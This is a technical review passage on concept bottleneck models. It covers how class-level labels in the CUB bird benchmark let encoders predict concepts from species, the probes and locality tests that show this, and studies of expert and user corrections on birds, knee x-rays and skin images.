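It is easy to keep class labels from influencing concept labels. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, an AI annotator gets the name of a concept, some reference pictures and a grid of 25 images, and marks the concept as present or absent in each image. Class labels are used only to select the images, which come from across the classes so that a concept doesn't become tied to one of them and a cat with a collar can get the right label.

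For labels that already exist, the control suggested earlier for the knee x-rays can expose the defect. It shuffles the concept labels only among images of the *same class*. If an encoder trained on the shuffled labels predicts the original test labels as well as before, it has learned nothing about the concepts beyond which class they go with. Park's shuffle across all images can't detect this, because it destroys the class information too.

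### A few labels from experts

A compromise is to have experts label a small sample of images and use an AI model to help estimate the labels for the rest. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a model such as CLIP only to place images on a kind of map, where similar images are close together. Once experts have labeled the concepts in a few images, a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates each concept in the others from the labeled images nearby, with more uncertainty where there are none. The influence of a labeled image at distance $d$ on the map falls off as $e^{-d^2/2\rho^2}$, with a range $\rho$ that the method learns from the data.

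In their experiments on four datasets, this method predicted concepts more accurately than CBMs that relied on AI labels alone, even when experts had labeled only 1% of the images. The estimated probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the concept was present. Debole and colleagues think CLIP's map is more reliable than its label for any single image, which would explain why so few corrections help so much.

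Expert labels can still depend on facts the model doesn't receive. If a radiologist labels edema after seeing the patient's earlier scans, two nearly identical x-rays may get opposite labels, and the model's estimate for similar x-rays will move toward 50%. That estimate is appropriate for a model that receives one image, but a developer might take it as a sign that more expert labels are needed. If 500 labels are available, it would be better to have the experts work from the single x-ray, and to use some of the labels to have two experts read the same images.

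## Where accuracy on the standard bird benchmark comes from

The crowd workers who labeled the CUB bird photographs judged one picture at a time, so their labels describe roughly what a deployed encoder will receive. Most CBMs train instead on a cleaned-up version of those labels that Koh and colleagues made in 2020, and the cleaning changed what the labels mean.

### One list per species

Workers with no expertise in birds marked the attributes, with one worker per photograph. They disagreed about similar attributes, such as whether a belly was red or rufous (reddish brown). To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the label "black wings". The researchers then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote, which cut the list from 312 to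 112. Later work, such as *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), kept both the shorter list and the shared labels.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting labels are wrong for some photographs, because parts of the bird can be hidden and because a species' appearance can vary by sex and age. If most photographs of a species show a red male, a photograph of a brown female is labeled "red" too.

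After the vote, the concept list is a function of the species, $c = h(y)$. A network that recognizes a blue jay therefore has all it needs to fill in the 112 concepts, including the color of legs that are hidden in the grass. According to Saralajew and colleagues, who audited the benchmark, every species also has its own list, so the list gives away the species as well. In the notation used earlier,

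$$I(Y;C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X),$$

which means that the recorded concepts settle whatever the photograph leaves open about the species. The fact missing at deployment is then the answer itself.

A small calculation shows how well a model could do by looking concepts up. Suppose a network recognizes the species in 76% of photographs, and otherwise picks a similar species whose list differs in 16 of the 112 places. If it simply outputs the list for the species it picked, its concept accuracy is

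$$0.76 + 0.24 \times \frac{96}{112} = 96.6\%.$$

Koh and colleagues' independent model had the same concept accuracy, 96.6%, and identified the species correctly 76% of the time. The figure of 16 is invented, so the match doesn't prove that their model works this way, but the high concept accuracy isn't evidence against it either.

### How well the lists match the photographs

Saralajew and colleagues compared the species lists with what the workers had recorded for each photograph. The 82% agreement mentioned earlier means that a typical photograph differs from its species list on about 20 of 112 concepts. In nearly two-thirds of these conflicts, the worker marked a concept missing from the list, and in the rest, the worker didn't mark a concept that was on it. The workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement, since agreement rose only to 84% when the researchers kept just the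 labels that workers were most certain of, about 55% of the total.

Even 82% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the labels are "absent". Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, found nearly the same overall agreement, 82.5%. But for 17 concepts they examined more closely, the workers confirmed only 57.5% of the "present" labels. One of the models tested in *SUB*, which has a separate network for each concept, reached 79.4% concept accuracy, apparently by predicting "absent" almost every time.

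Saralajew and colleagues conclude that an encoder following the evidence in each photograph would match the species lists only about 82% of the time. They argue that published models, which reach about 95%, must therefore be predicting concepts that aren't visible. This is probably right for many concepts, but 82% is not a strict limit, because some of the conflicts between workers' labels and the species lists are the workers' mistakes. If a worker called a rufous belly red and the majority didn't, an accurate encoder would match the majority's label.

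One of the audit's own results points the same way. CBMs trained on the individual workers' labels matched new labels of that kind 80% of the time, but they matched the species lists 84% of the time, although they had never trained on them. An encoder that learns from many inconsistent workers tends to learn their average opinion, which is closer to a majority vote than any one worker is. (An encoder that recognizes species would produce the same pattern, so this result can't separate the two explanations.)

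### What the concepts alone can support

If a CBM identifies birds by their concepts, its accuracy should be related to how much the concepts reveal. To estimate this, Saralajew and colleagues trained logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees on the workers' per-image labels, without the images. They left out the species lists, which a classifier could use as a lookup table. The neural network did best, identifying 37.5% of the birds. Guessing would get 0.5%, so the concepts are informative, but widely used CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs) get more than 70%.

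This *concept-only reference accuracy* is the true-concept accuracy of the per-image labels. The deployed models do far better than the recorded concepts would allow, which is the opposite of the biopsy example, where the recorded marker made the model look better than it could be in use.

The excess may be legitimate. A worker's label records only that a wing is blue, whereas an encoder's score can reflect how blue it is or how much of it is blue. Encoders can also average out the workers' mistakes, while the classifiers used each photograph's labels, mistakes included. And the standard split provides only about 24 training photographs per species, which is not much for learning 200 species from 112 noisy labels. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a range, not a ceiling. The gap between 37.5% and 70% is a good reason to investigate where the accuracy comes from,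 but it doesn't identify the source.

### Recovering the species from the scores

The extra accuracy could come from information that bypasses the concept scores or from information contained in them. To find out which, Saralajew and colleagues used *leakage probes*. They froze a trained model, recorded its concept scores for each photograph, and trained a new logistic regression to predict the species from those scores alone. If this probe does worse than the model, the model may be using something besides the scores. They call the difference in accuracy the *bypass gap*.

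| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species lists | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 7.2 |
| CBM, species lists | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 3.6 |
| CEM, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 15.3 |
| CBM, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | 1.0 |

A CEM's label predictor receives several numbers for each concept, so it can use information that the concept scores leave out. A logistic regression probe on these numbers reached 75.0% accuracy with the species lists and 68.6% with the per-image labels, close to the CEM's own accuracy in both cases. The numbers therefore contained the information missing from the scores, in a form that logistic regression could use.

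A bypass can't explain the CBM's gap, because the label predictor in a standard CBM receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that part of the gap arises because the CBM's own label predictor was trained together with its encoder, whereas the probe was trained afterward. If a model without a bypass can show a gap of 3.6 points, the CEM's 7.2-point gap is by itself only moderately strong evidence of a bypass, but the 15.3-point gap is much harder to explain without one.

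Rounding the scores to yes or no usually limits concept leakage, but with species lists it lowered both models' accuracy by less than a point, because a list of yeses and nos can still identify the species. In a further test, Saralajew and colleagues rounded a CEM's scores and looked for the species with the most similar list. On average, the closest list differed in only 3.9 of 112 places, and it belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time. So the CEM's output is usually very close to some species' complete list, although a real photograph typically differs from its species' list in about 20 places.

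### Shrinking what each score can depend on

The probes don't show how information about the species gets into the scores. An encoder might recognize a blue jay by its overall appearance and infer that it has a blue crown, or it might detect the blue crown directly. Saralajew and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by limiting the *receptive field*, the part of the photograph that can affect a given feature in the network. In an ordinary network such as ResNet50, the receptive field covers most or all of the image, but in a *BagNet* each feature depends on one small square patch. A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of a 224-pixel image, which is enough to show a beak but not a whole bird.

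For each concept, the model compares every patch with a learned pattern and takes the best match as the score. The model was trained on the species lists but not on the species themselves, and a probe was then fitted to the scores.

| Network | Width of patch | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
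| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Replacing the whole image with 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Saralajew and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside the local patch. The bottom rows are less useful for this argument because small patches also hide the concepts themselves. A nine-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a wing, and a concept accuracy of 76.2% is no better than answering "absent" every time.

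The comparison between the top two rows also has a weakness, because ResNet50 and BagNet-33 are different networks, and a BagNet may be worse at extracting detail even from the right patch. The researchers acknowledge that changing the network may change more than locality, and that they didn't test every combination of design choices. For example, they tried joint training only with BagNet-33. Their experiments support an account of how species information gets into the scores, but don't show exactly how much each factor contributes to a CBM's 70%.

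Joint training had the effect expected from research on concept leakage. When BagNet-33 was also trained to identify the species, the probe's accuracy at predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy, which measures how well the scores describe the bird, fell from 90% to 71%.

The evidence on two other design choices was less clear. The researchers had suspected that concepts pick up species information when they all share one set of features, but giving each concept its own features *raised* ResNet50's probe accuracy from 65% to 72%, along with its concept accuracy. They had also suspected the overall size of the feature values, which can raise many concept scores at once. In a separate experiment on a standard CBM, removing the effect of size cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% and barely changed concept accuracy. Size evidently mattered in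 that model, but it can't be essential in general, because none of the networks in the table above use it.

With all of these restrictions in place, the BagNet-33 model reaches 43% accuracy, close to the reference of 37.5%. Saralajew and colleagues interpret this as the level that the annotations support. The comparison is loose, because the 43% comes from training on species lists and the 37.5% from per-image labels. When the same model was trained on per-image labels, its scores supported only 25% accuracy.

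### Heads that stand in for wings

When an encoder is limited to small patches, researchers can check which patch produced a score. CUB records the positions of the beak, wings, tail and other parts in each photograph, and training never used these positions. Saralajew and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if its highest-scoring patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part. They included only cases in which the part was visible, the worker who labelled the concept was fairly sure of it, and the model had predicted it.

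| Part the concept describes | Correctly located, species lists | Correctly located, per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With the species lists, the model mostly used the head as evidence for wing, body and tail concepts. This happens because every photograph of a species has the same "yellow wing" label, whether or not the wing is visible. Any patch that identifies the species therefore predicts the label as well as the wing does. Bird species often differ most clearly in the head, so the head is the most reliable patch for predicting almost every concept on the list.

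Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because they vary within a species, but they don't remove it. In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs such as "yellow wing" and "yellow belly" and checked whether the patch for each was closer to its own part than to the other. The score was 56.9% with per-image labels and 51.9% with species lists, where chance is 50%. With either kind of label, the models almost never located tails and legs correctly, perhaps because these parts are small and at the edge of the bird.

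The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. For the restricted model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.437, compared with about 0.08 when they blurred a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, but blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

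Blurring the right part lowered the CEM's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, but the same blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

Small drops are expected when scores are already extreme. If a concept's raw score fell by half, from 6 to 3, its probability would fall only from 0.998 to 0.953. But this can't explain why blurring an *unrelated* part lowered the CEM's scores by nearly as much, about 0.031.

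### Earlier tests with masks and saliency maps

Other researchers had found the same insensitivity with different methods. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define *locality* as the requirement that a concept prediction depend only on the features needed to determine that concept. They blacked out either the relevant part of each bird or an unrelated part and measured how much the concept's score changed on average.

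| Model and images | Relevant part masked | Unrelated part masked |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CEM, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CBM, artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| CEM, artificial shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |

In one example, the model still predicted a bird's tail color after the tail was blacked out. In the artificial images, the positions of the squares and triangles were unrelated, and every label was correct. On these images, the CBM responded almost ten times as strongly to the right mask as to the wrong one. So a CBM can learn to use the right region, and something about the bird data prevents it. But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because the CEM responded about equally to both masks on the same artificial images.

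In a harsher test on the artificial images, Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes they could make outside a concept's region. These changes could completely reverse the predictions of their deepest CBM. Such images would not occur by accident, so this result bears more on deliberate attacks than on how the model handles ordinary photographs.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used saliency maps to find the most influential point for each bird concept, then checked whether a 90-pixel box around it contained the corresponding body part. For standard CBMs built on eight different networks, the box contained that part in only 12% to 26% of predictions. One CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and removing the bird's head from the image lowered it only to 82.7%.

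They then built a CBM that compares learned patterns with separate image regions and added training terms that keep those regions aligned with the picture. It located 42% to 71% of the concepts correctly, and it identified 79% to 84% of the birds, slightly more than the standard CBMs did. This complicates the argument from BagNets, where limiting the model to local evidence lowered accuracy by 29 points.

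The comparison has two limitations. Huang and colleagues located the standard CBMs' evidence with saliency maps but their own model's evidence with its internal maps, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. Also, in a deep network, the feature stored for one region can contain information from the rest of the image, which a BagNet's design prevents. However, when Huang and colleagues deleted the relevant part of the bird, their full model's concept accuracy fell much more than that of a simpler version without the added terms. A model may therefore be able to make better use of the right region without losing much accuracy, although it remains unclear how local their model's evidence is.

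### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Masking only removes evidence, whereas Bader and colleagues added evidence for a different answer by generating realistic pictures of birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An encoder that recognizes the species and infers its attributes from that should still predict a blue crown.

Image generators similarly tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel, one of the altered jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown, and forced the two to share most of their early steps. After automatic and human checks, they had 38,400 pictures covering 33 species and 768 combinations of a species with a new attribute.

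| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute no longer reported | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species lists | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| CBM, per-image labels | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| CEM, species lists | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Human volunteers | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

(Both CBMs here trained independently. The last figure in the bottom row is the workers' agreement with the species lists.)

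The CBM trained on species lists was almost perfect by the usual measure, but it failed to detect the new attribute in most pictures and still predicted the old one in about half. For the blue jay with the yellow crown, it output exactly the concept list for an ordinary blue jay. This is the most direct evidence that the model looks up concepts by species.

Every CBM detected the new attribute less than half the time, which Bader and colleagues stress is worse than a coin flip. A coin flip is too harsh a baseline, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a sensible encoder predicts "present" much less than half the time. The gap between the models and the volunteers is more informative. Part of that gap may exist because the pictures were generated and the encoders had trained only on real photographs, but unfamiliar pictures alone wouldn't explain why the errors so often matched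 the original species.

Training on per-image labels made the CBM better at dropping the old attribute but worse at detecting the new one. These labels were evidently not enough, because they were still noisy and the training photographs still contained no blue jays with yellow crowns. An encoder could therefore do well without learning to tell the crown from the rest of the bird.

### Labels that lead to the right place

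Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested whether better labels would fix the problem without changing the model. They generated 10,000 pictures, each showing three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the task was to name the poker hand. Every label was correct, every labeled card was visible, and the cards appeared in many combinations.

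The CBMs predicted over 99.9% of the concepts correctly. According to the saliency maps, about 70% to 80% of the evidence in favor of a card came from the card itself. For a network trained without concept labels, the figure was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over all three cards would give.

They then made a version with class-level labels, in which each type of hand always contained the same three cards. These labels were just as accurate, and concept accuracy rose slightly to 99.99%. But for most concepts, the evidence no longer came from the right card. For example, the two of hearts and the four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush and always together, so the encoder could not learn from the training data which was which. It did learn to find the four of clubs, which appeared in two types of hand, with different cards in each.

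This separates two defects in the bird labels. The species lists are wrong for many photographs, but even from a perfectly accurate list, an encoder wouldn't learn to find the wing if the same wing always came with the same head. Raman and colleagues found a similar effect on three datasets, including the birds. A concept's score depended less on what else was in the picture when the training data contained more combinations of concepts.

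Results on real medical images were more mixed. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on CheXpert, the chest x-rays whose labels a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and compared the saliency maps with regions that radiologists had outlined. In some examples, the evidence for a finding such as fluid around the lungs was inside the outline. But averaged over images, even the best-located concepts had less than 40% of their evidence inside the outlines. With a class-level version of the dataset, the encoder used much the same area for every finding. It scored better on "lung opacity" than with the original dataset, probably because that area happened to overlap the correct region.

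CheXpert's labels are less accurate and less independent than the playing-card labels, so this fits Furby and colleagues' explanation. It also means that the clearest successes come from artificial images, where the researchers controlled which concepts appeared together. Developers can ask annotators to label only what is visible, but they usually can't control which conditions occur together in patients. Fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, for example, will still occur in the same people.

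The audit's figures apply only to CUB. The most important difference with the knee x-rays is that each x-ray has its own concept labels, so a model can't look up a knee's concepts from its severity grade. But bone spurs and a narrowed joint tend to occur together, so a CBM could predict one partly from the other. To measure how much it does this, one could mask the joint space and check whether the score for narrowing falls more than the score for bone spurs.

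## Correcting concepts after deployment and the experts it assumes

A person can intervene to supply a fact that the model lacks at deployment. Koh and colleagues consider this especially useful where people can identify the concepts more easily than the answer. For example, most people can see that a bird's wing is red without knowing the species. In most published tests, however, a program copies in the recorded labels, so the results don't show whether a person could have known those values.

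### How a correction reaches the answer

Suppose a user corrects the concepts in a set $S$. The label predictor then receives

$$\tilde{c}_j = \begin{cases} c_j & \text{if } j \in S \\ \hat{c}_j & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde{y} = f(\tilde{c}).$$

In a standard CBM, the encoder doesn't run again after a concept is corrected, so the other concept scores stay the same. For example, correcting a bird's wing color doesn't change the score for its belly color, even if the two usually go together.

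If $f$ takes probabilities, the user's "yes" becomes 1 and "no" becomes 0. But Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass $f$ raw scores called *logits*. A logit $\ell_j$ corresponds to the probability $\sigma(\ell_j) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell_j})$, which reaches 1 only if the logit is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to the 95th percentile of that concept's logits over the training data for "yes", and to the 5th percentile for "no". If those percentiles are 3 and −6, a "yes" sets the probability to 95% and a "no" sets it to 0.2%.

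This rule is crude for rare concepts. The rarest bird concepts belong to 10 of the 200 species, or about 5% of the photographs. Even with a good encoder, the 95th percentile then falls near the border between birds that have the concept and birds that don't, so a user's firm "yes" may enter the model as an uncertain value. Koh and colleagues suspect that the rule partly explains why these models respond less well to corrections than the independent model. When they trained a joint model on probabilities instead, it responded better, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

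The training scheme also affects how much corrections help. An independently trained label predictor learns from true concept values, so corrected concepts resemble what it saw in training. On the knee x-rays, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once the program had replaced all ten concepts. A joint model with a very small weight on the concept loss became slightly less accurate when it received the true values.

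### Two corrections on a knee x-ray

Koh and colleagues' best-known intervention result is on knee data. They used a validation set to choose one order for correcting concepts, which they applied to every patient. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The simulation is fairly realistic in one respect, since a radiologist in a clinic would have the x-ray from which most of these concepts can be read. The recorded values also came mostly from a single radiologist rather than a panel. Koh and colleagues take the result as a hint that a radiologist and a CBM together might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would need careful studies with people.

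The benefit of correcting concepts is likely to be smaller in practice, for two reasons. First, the concept grades and the severity grades come from the same study, so corrections from a radiologist elsewhere, with a different idea of what counts as a moderate spur, may help less. Second, the concepts largely define the severity grade, so a radiologist who has graded the spurs and the joint space has already done much of the work the model was supposed to save.

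### Perfect accuracy on birds

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept reduced the error on the bird photographs to 0%. This follows from the class-level labels, which give each species its own list of concepts. Once the program has overwritten all 112 scores, the label predictor receives nothing from the photograph and would do equally well with a blank image.

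Shin and colleagues ran the same test on SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin conditions in which experts marked concepts for each image. The models had to tell malignant conditions from benign ones using 22 concepts. With every concept corrected, the error was still around 29%. This figure averages the error rates for the two classes, so a model that always answered "benign" would score 50%. Even correct concepts don't always determine the diagnosis, because two patients can have the same 22 concept values and different diagnoses. For sequential and joint models, corrections increased the error, which Shin and colleagues suspect happened because of the short concept list and concept leakage.

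Koh and colleagues warned that their bird results were optimistic, because they assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts. To make the test more realistic, they corrected a concept only if the photograph showed the relevant part of the bird.

Shin and colleagues tested what happens without that precaution. A common practice is to set a concept to zero when the annotator can't see the part. They applied this rule only to photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so nothing needed correcting. The error rose steadily, to more than seven times its original level. A black tern has black wings, and the label predictor has learned to associate them with the species. If the wings are out of view, a zero correctly records that no black wing is visible, but the model treats it as evidence against a black tern.

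Majority voting can also make a true answer harmful. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. A user who sees white underparts and enters "white" can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. To help the model, the user would have to enter "black", which requires already knowing that the bird is a black tern and what most black terns look like. Shin and colleagues point out that majority values are not available in practice.

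When they trained on the original labels for each photograph instead, corrections made the model worse overall. Correcting concepts chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty never reduced the error. Even when the program corrected the encoder's largest mistakes first, the error began to rise after about ten concepts. As the audit of the bird benchmark suggested, an encoder's scores can contain more information about the species than one crowd worker's yes-or-no answers, so replacing the scores with those answers can lose more information than it adds.

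Recent papers still simulate experts in this way. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies images from written captions and tests "human intervention" by adding the top-ranked concept of the image's true class to the caption. Accuracy on the most frequently confused classes rose by 12 to 14 points, but only someone who knew the class could have chosen that concept. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead raises the score of every concept that the image's labels mark as present. On the birds, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. This is a net gain, because the procedure corrected 61% of the errors but also made 10% of the previously correct predictions wrong.

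### Choosing which concepts to ask about

A birdwatcher won't check 112 concepts, so researchers usually limit how many corrections the simulated expert can make. Skirzyński and colleagues, for example, set a limit for each image. The order of corrections then matters a great deal. In Shin and colleagues' bird experiment, halving the error took 43 corrections when concepts were chosen at random, but only 12 when the concepts with predicted probabilities closest to 50% were corrected first.

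They also used the time that crowd workers had spent to estimate how long corrections take, and got about 0.7 seconds per concept. At that rate, 12 corrections take about 8 seconds, 43 take 30 seconds, and the whole list takes 78 seconds. The encoder needs about 0.02 seconds for a photograph, so the human corrections take most of the time even when the question is as easy as the color of a wing.

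Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider settings such as emergency rooms, where staff have time to check only a few concepts and may lack full expertise. They approximate the label predictor by a sum of small decision trees and use the trees to rank combinations of up to three concepts to check in each case. In one example, a model predicted five stars for a restaurant review when the reviewer had given four, because it put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review never mentions. Their method listed that concept among the first three to check, and one round of corrections fixed the rating. The other methods they tried never fixed it.

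### Who could supply the value

These costs assume that the answer is in front of the user. Concepts differ widely in this respect.

| Concept | What a person needs in order to supply it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Color of a visible wing | The photograph | A second or so of attention |
| Color of a hidden wing | The species, or another photograph | The species is the answer |
| Bone spur | The x-ray and a radiologist | Close to grading the knee by hand |
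| Narrowing since the last visit | An earlier x-ray | New patients have none |
| Atypical pigment network in a mole | A dermatoscope and the patient | A phone app has neither |
| Tissue marker | A biopsy | An invasive procedure and a wait for the result |

When a person intervenes on the wing or the bone spur, they read the same image better than the encoder does. Intervening on the pigment network or the tissue marker requires a new measurement, so a result that includes that measurement describes a different procedure from using the image alone.

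The earlier biopsy example, in which the marker agrees with the disease in 95% of cases, makes the difference concrete. If whoever supplies the marker is right with probability $r$, the accuracy of the diagnosis is

$$0.95\,r + 0.05\,(1-r) = 0.05 + 0.9\,r.$$

When the encoder reads the marker correctly 80% of the time, the model's predictions are 77% accurate. A radiologist who has only the image and reads the marker correctly 70% of the time would lower this to 68% by overruling the encoder in every case. Reaching 95% requires reading the marker correctly every time ($r = 1$), which means doing the biopsy.

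But a doctor with the biopsy result doesn't need this model, because the image adds nothing once the marker is known. The model would still be useful if the image also showed other concepts that bear on the diagnosis, because the encoder could predict those while the laboratory supplied the marker. The marker would then be an ordinary input for patients with a biopsy result, and developers should test the model separately on patients with and without one.

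The model can also help decide who gets a biopsy. Suppose half the images are clear and half are unclear, and the encoder's confidence shows which are which. If it reads the marker correctly in 95% of clear images and 65% of unclear ones, its average is still 80%, and the model's diagnoses are still right 77% of the time. If the hospital does biopsies only for patients with unclear images, diagnostic accuracy is 95% for them and 90.5% for the rest, or about 93% overall. Doing biopsies on a random half of the patients would give 86%. Using the encoder's confidence therefore gives the hospital most of the benefit of universal biopsies with half as many procedures. This is a good reason to deploy a model whose concept needs a test, but its accuracy should be reported as 93% with biopsies for half the patients.

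### People who are unsure or wrong

Real people also make mistakes about concepts they can see. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 volunteers to describe two bird photographs each by dividing 100% among the possible answers for each of 28 properties. Their 4,984 answers form the CUB-S dataset. The models had got about half of the photographs wrong, so the test is harder than ordinary use.

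The volunteers tended to give unlikely options too little probability and likely options too much. Most were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. When Collins and colleagues fed the answers into concept embedding models, some answers corrected a wrong prediction and others made a right one wrong. In one photograph the bird's back was out of sight, so even an expert could not have determined its color. Collins and colleagues argue that forcing people to sound certain in such cases may be worse than accepting an uncertain answer.

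Models trained only on definite labels handled uncertain answers badly. On the original bird labels, where workers marked some answers "probably", accuracy depended on the number the researchers chose to represent that word. Training on uncertain labels made the models more robust, though too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

Another approach is to ask for help only when the person is likely to do better than the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a CBM that can hand any concept, or the final answer, to a person. Handing over a concept costs a fixed amount $\lambda$, measured in errors (and unrelated to the weight on the concept loss). The ideal rule under their objective is to ask when

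$$P(\text{model wrong}) > P(\text{person wrong}) + \lambda.$$

In the biopsy example, the encoder is wrong about the marker 20% of the time. Asking a radiologist who is wrong 30% of the time is not worthwhile, even if it is free. An error-free biopsy is worth ordering if it costs less than a fifth of what a wrong marker reading costs.

Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible annotators from the uncertainty that the CUB workers had recorded. Letting the model hand over concepts to these annotators gave no advantage over letting it hand over only the species, which the simulation generously assumed a person would always know. In one photograph of a sparrow, the model handed over five concepts, including the underparts, which were partly behind grass, and the back, which was hardly visible. The answers led to the right species. But as in this photograph, the concepts that are hardest for an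 encoder are often barely visible, so a person may be guessing too, which limits how much they can help.

To learn when to query the user, the model needs examples of the answers people actually gave. If a developer instead uses recorded labels that depend on a laboratory result, the model will learn as if the user were always right, and once deployed it will request help that the user can't give.

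### Corrections on unfamiliar images

An expert's help would be most useful when the model is given images unlike those it was trained on, such as x-rays from a faulty scanner. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested correction on such images by adding random black and white specks to them and then correcting the concepts. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. With every concept corrected, an ordinary CBM was 89.3% accurate on both clean and noisy images, while a concept embedding model was 90.6% accurate on clean images but only 75.3% on noisy ones.

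The ordinary CBM recovers because each correction sets a concept to a constant that doesn't depend on the image. In a concept embedding model, a correction chooses between two lists of numbers that are both computed from the noisy image, so the extra information they carry remains after the correction and misleads the label predictor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

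Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed list of numbers and adds an image-specific part multiplied by $1 - H(\hat{p}_i)$, where $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a predicted probability of 99%, the model keeps 92% of the image-specific part, and at 60% it keeps only 3%. After corrections on noisy images, MixCEM was considerably more accurate than earlier embedding models. Without corrections, however, it was still sensitive to noise. On birds with a quarter of the usual concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from about 75% to 30%. The concept embedding model's accuracy fell from 74% to 24%.

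In these tests, the supplied concept values stay just as accurate when the image gets noisier. A real expert would have to read them from the noisy image, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the expert can no longer make out a concept. Laboratory results such as blood tests avoid this problem because they don't depend on the image.

### Studies with real users

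Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people correct the concepts themselves. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten SkinCon images. A CBM that was right on 70% of the images gave them a second opinion. Only seven of the twelve changed any concepts, and they did so in about 32 of the 120 diagnoses. Roughly half of the 93 changes looked like corrections. In the rest, the participants seemed to be testing how the model would respond to different values.

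In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, and 23 of the 52 who could change its concepts did so. Interventions often increased people's trust in the model, sometimes when it was wrong, and neither study found a significant gain in accuracy. The skin study included so few doctors that it could easily have missed a moderate gain. But it does show that busy people act very differently from a simulated expert who corrects every concept.

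Larger studies found more favorable results, with some qualifications. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 705 people to different amounts of help from a CBM that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure".

| Help with the emails | Participants' accuracy |
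|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The model's answer only | 81% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% |
| Answer and concepts they could change | 83% |

The differences among the three kinds of help were not statistically significant overall. But on emails the model got wrong, participants who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. So seeing the concepts can help people notice a bad prediction even if they never change a concept.

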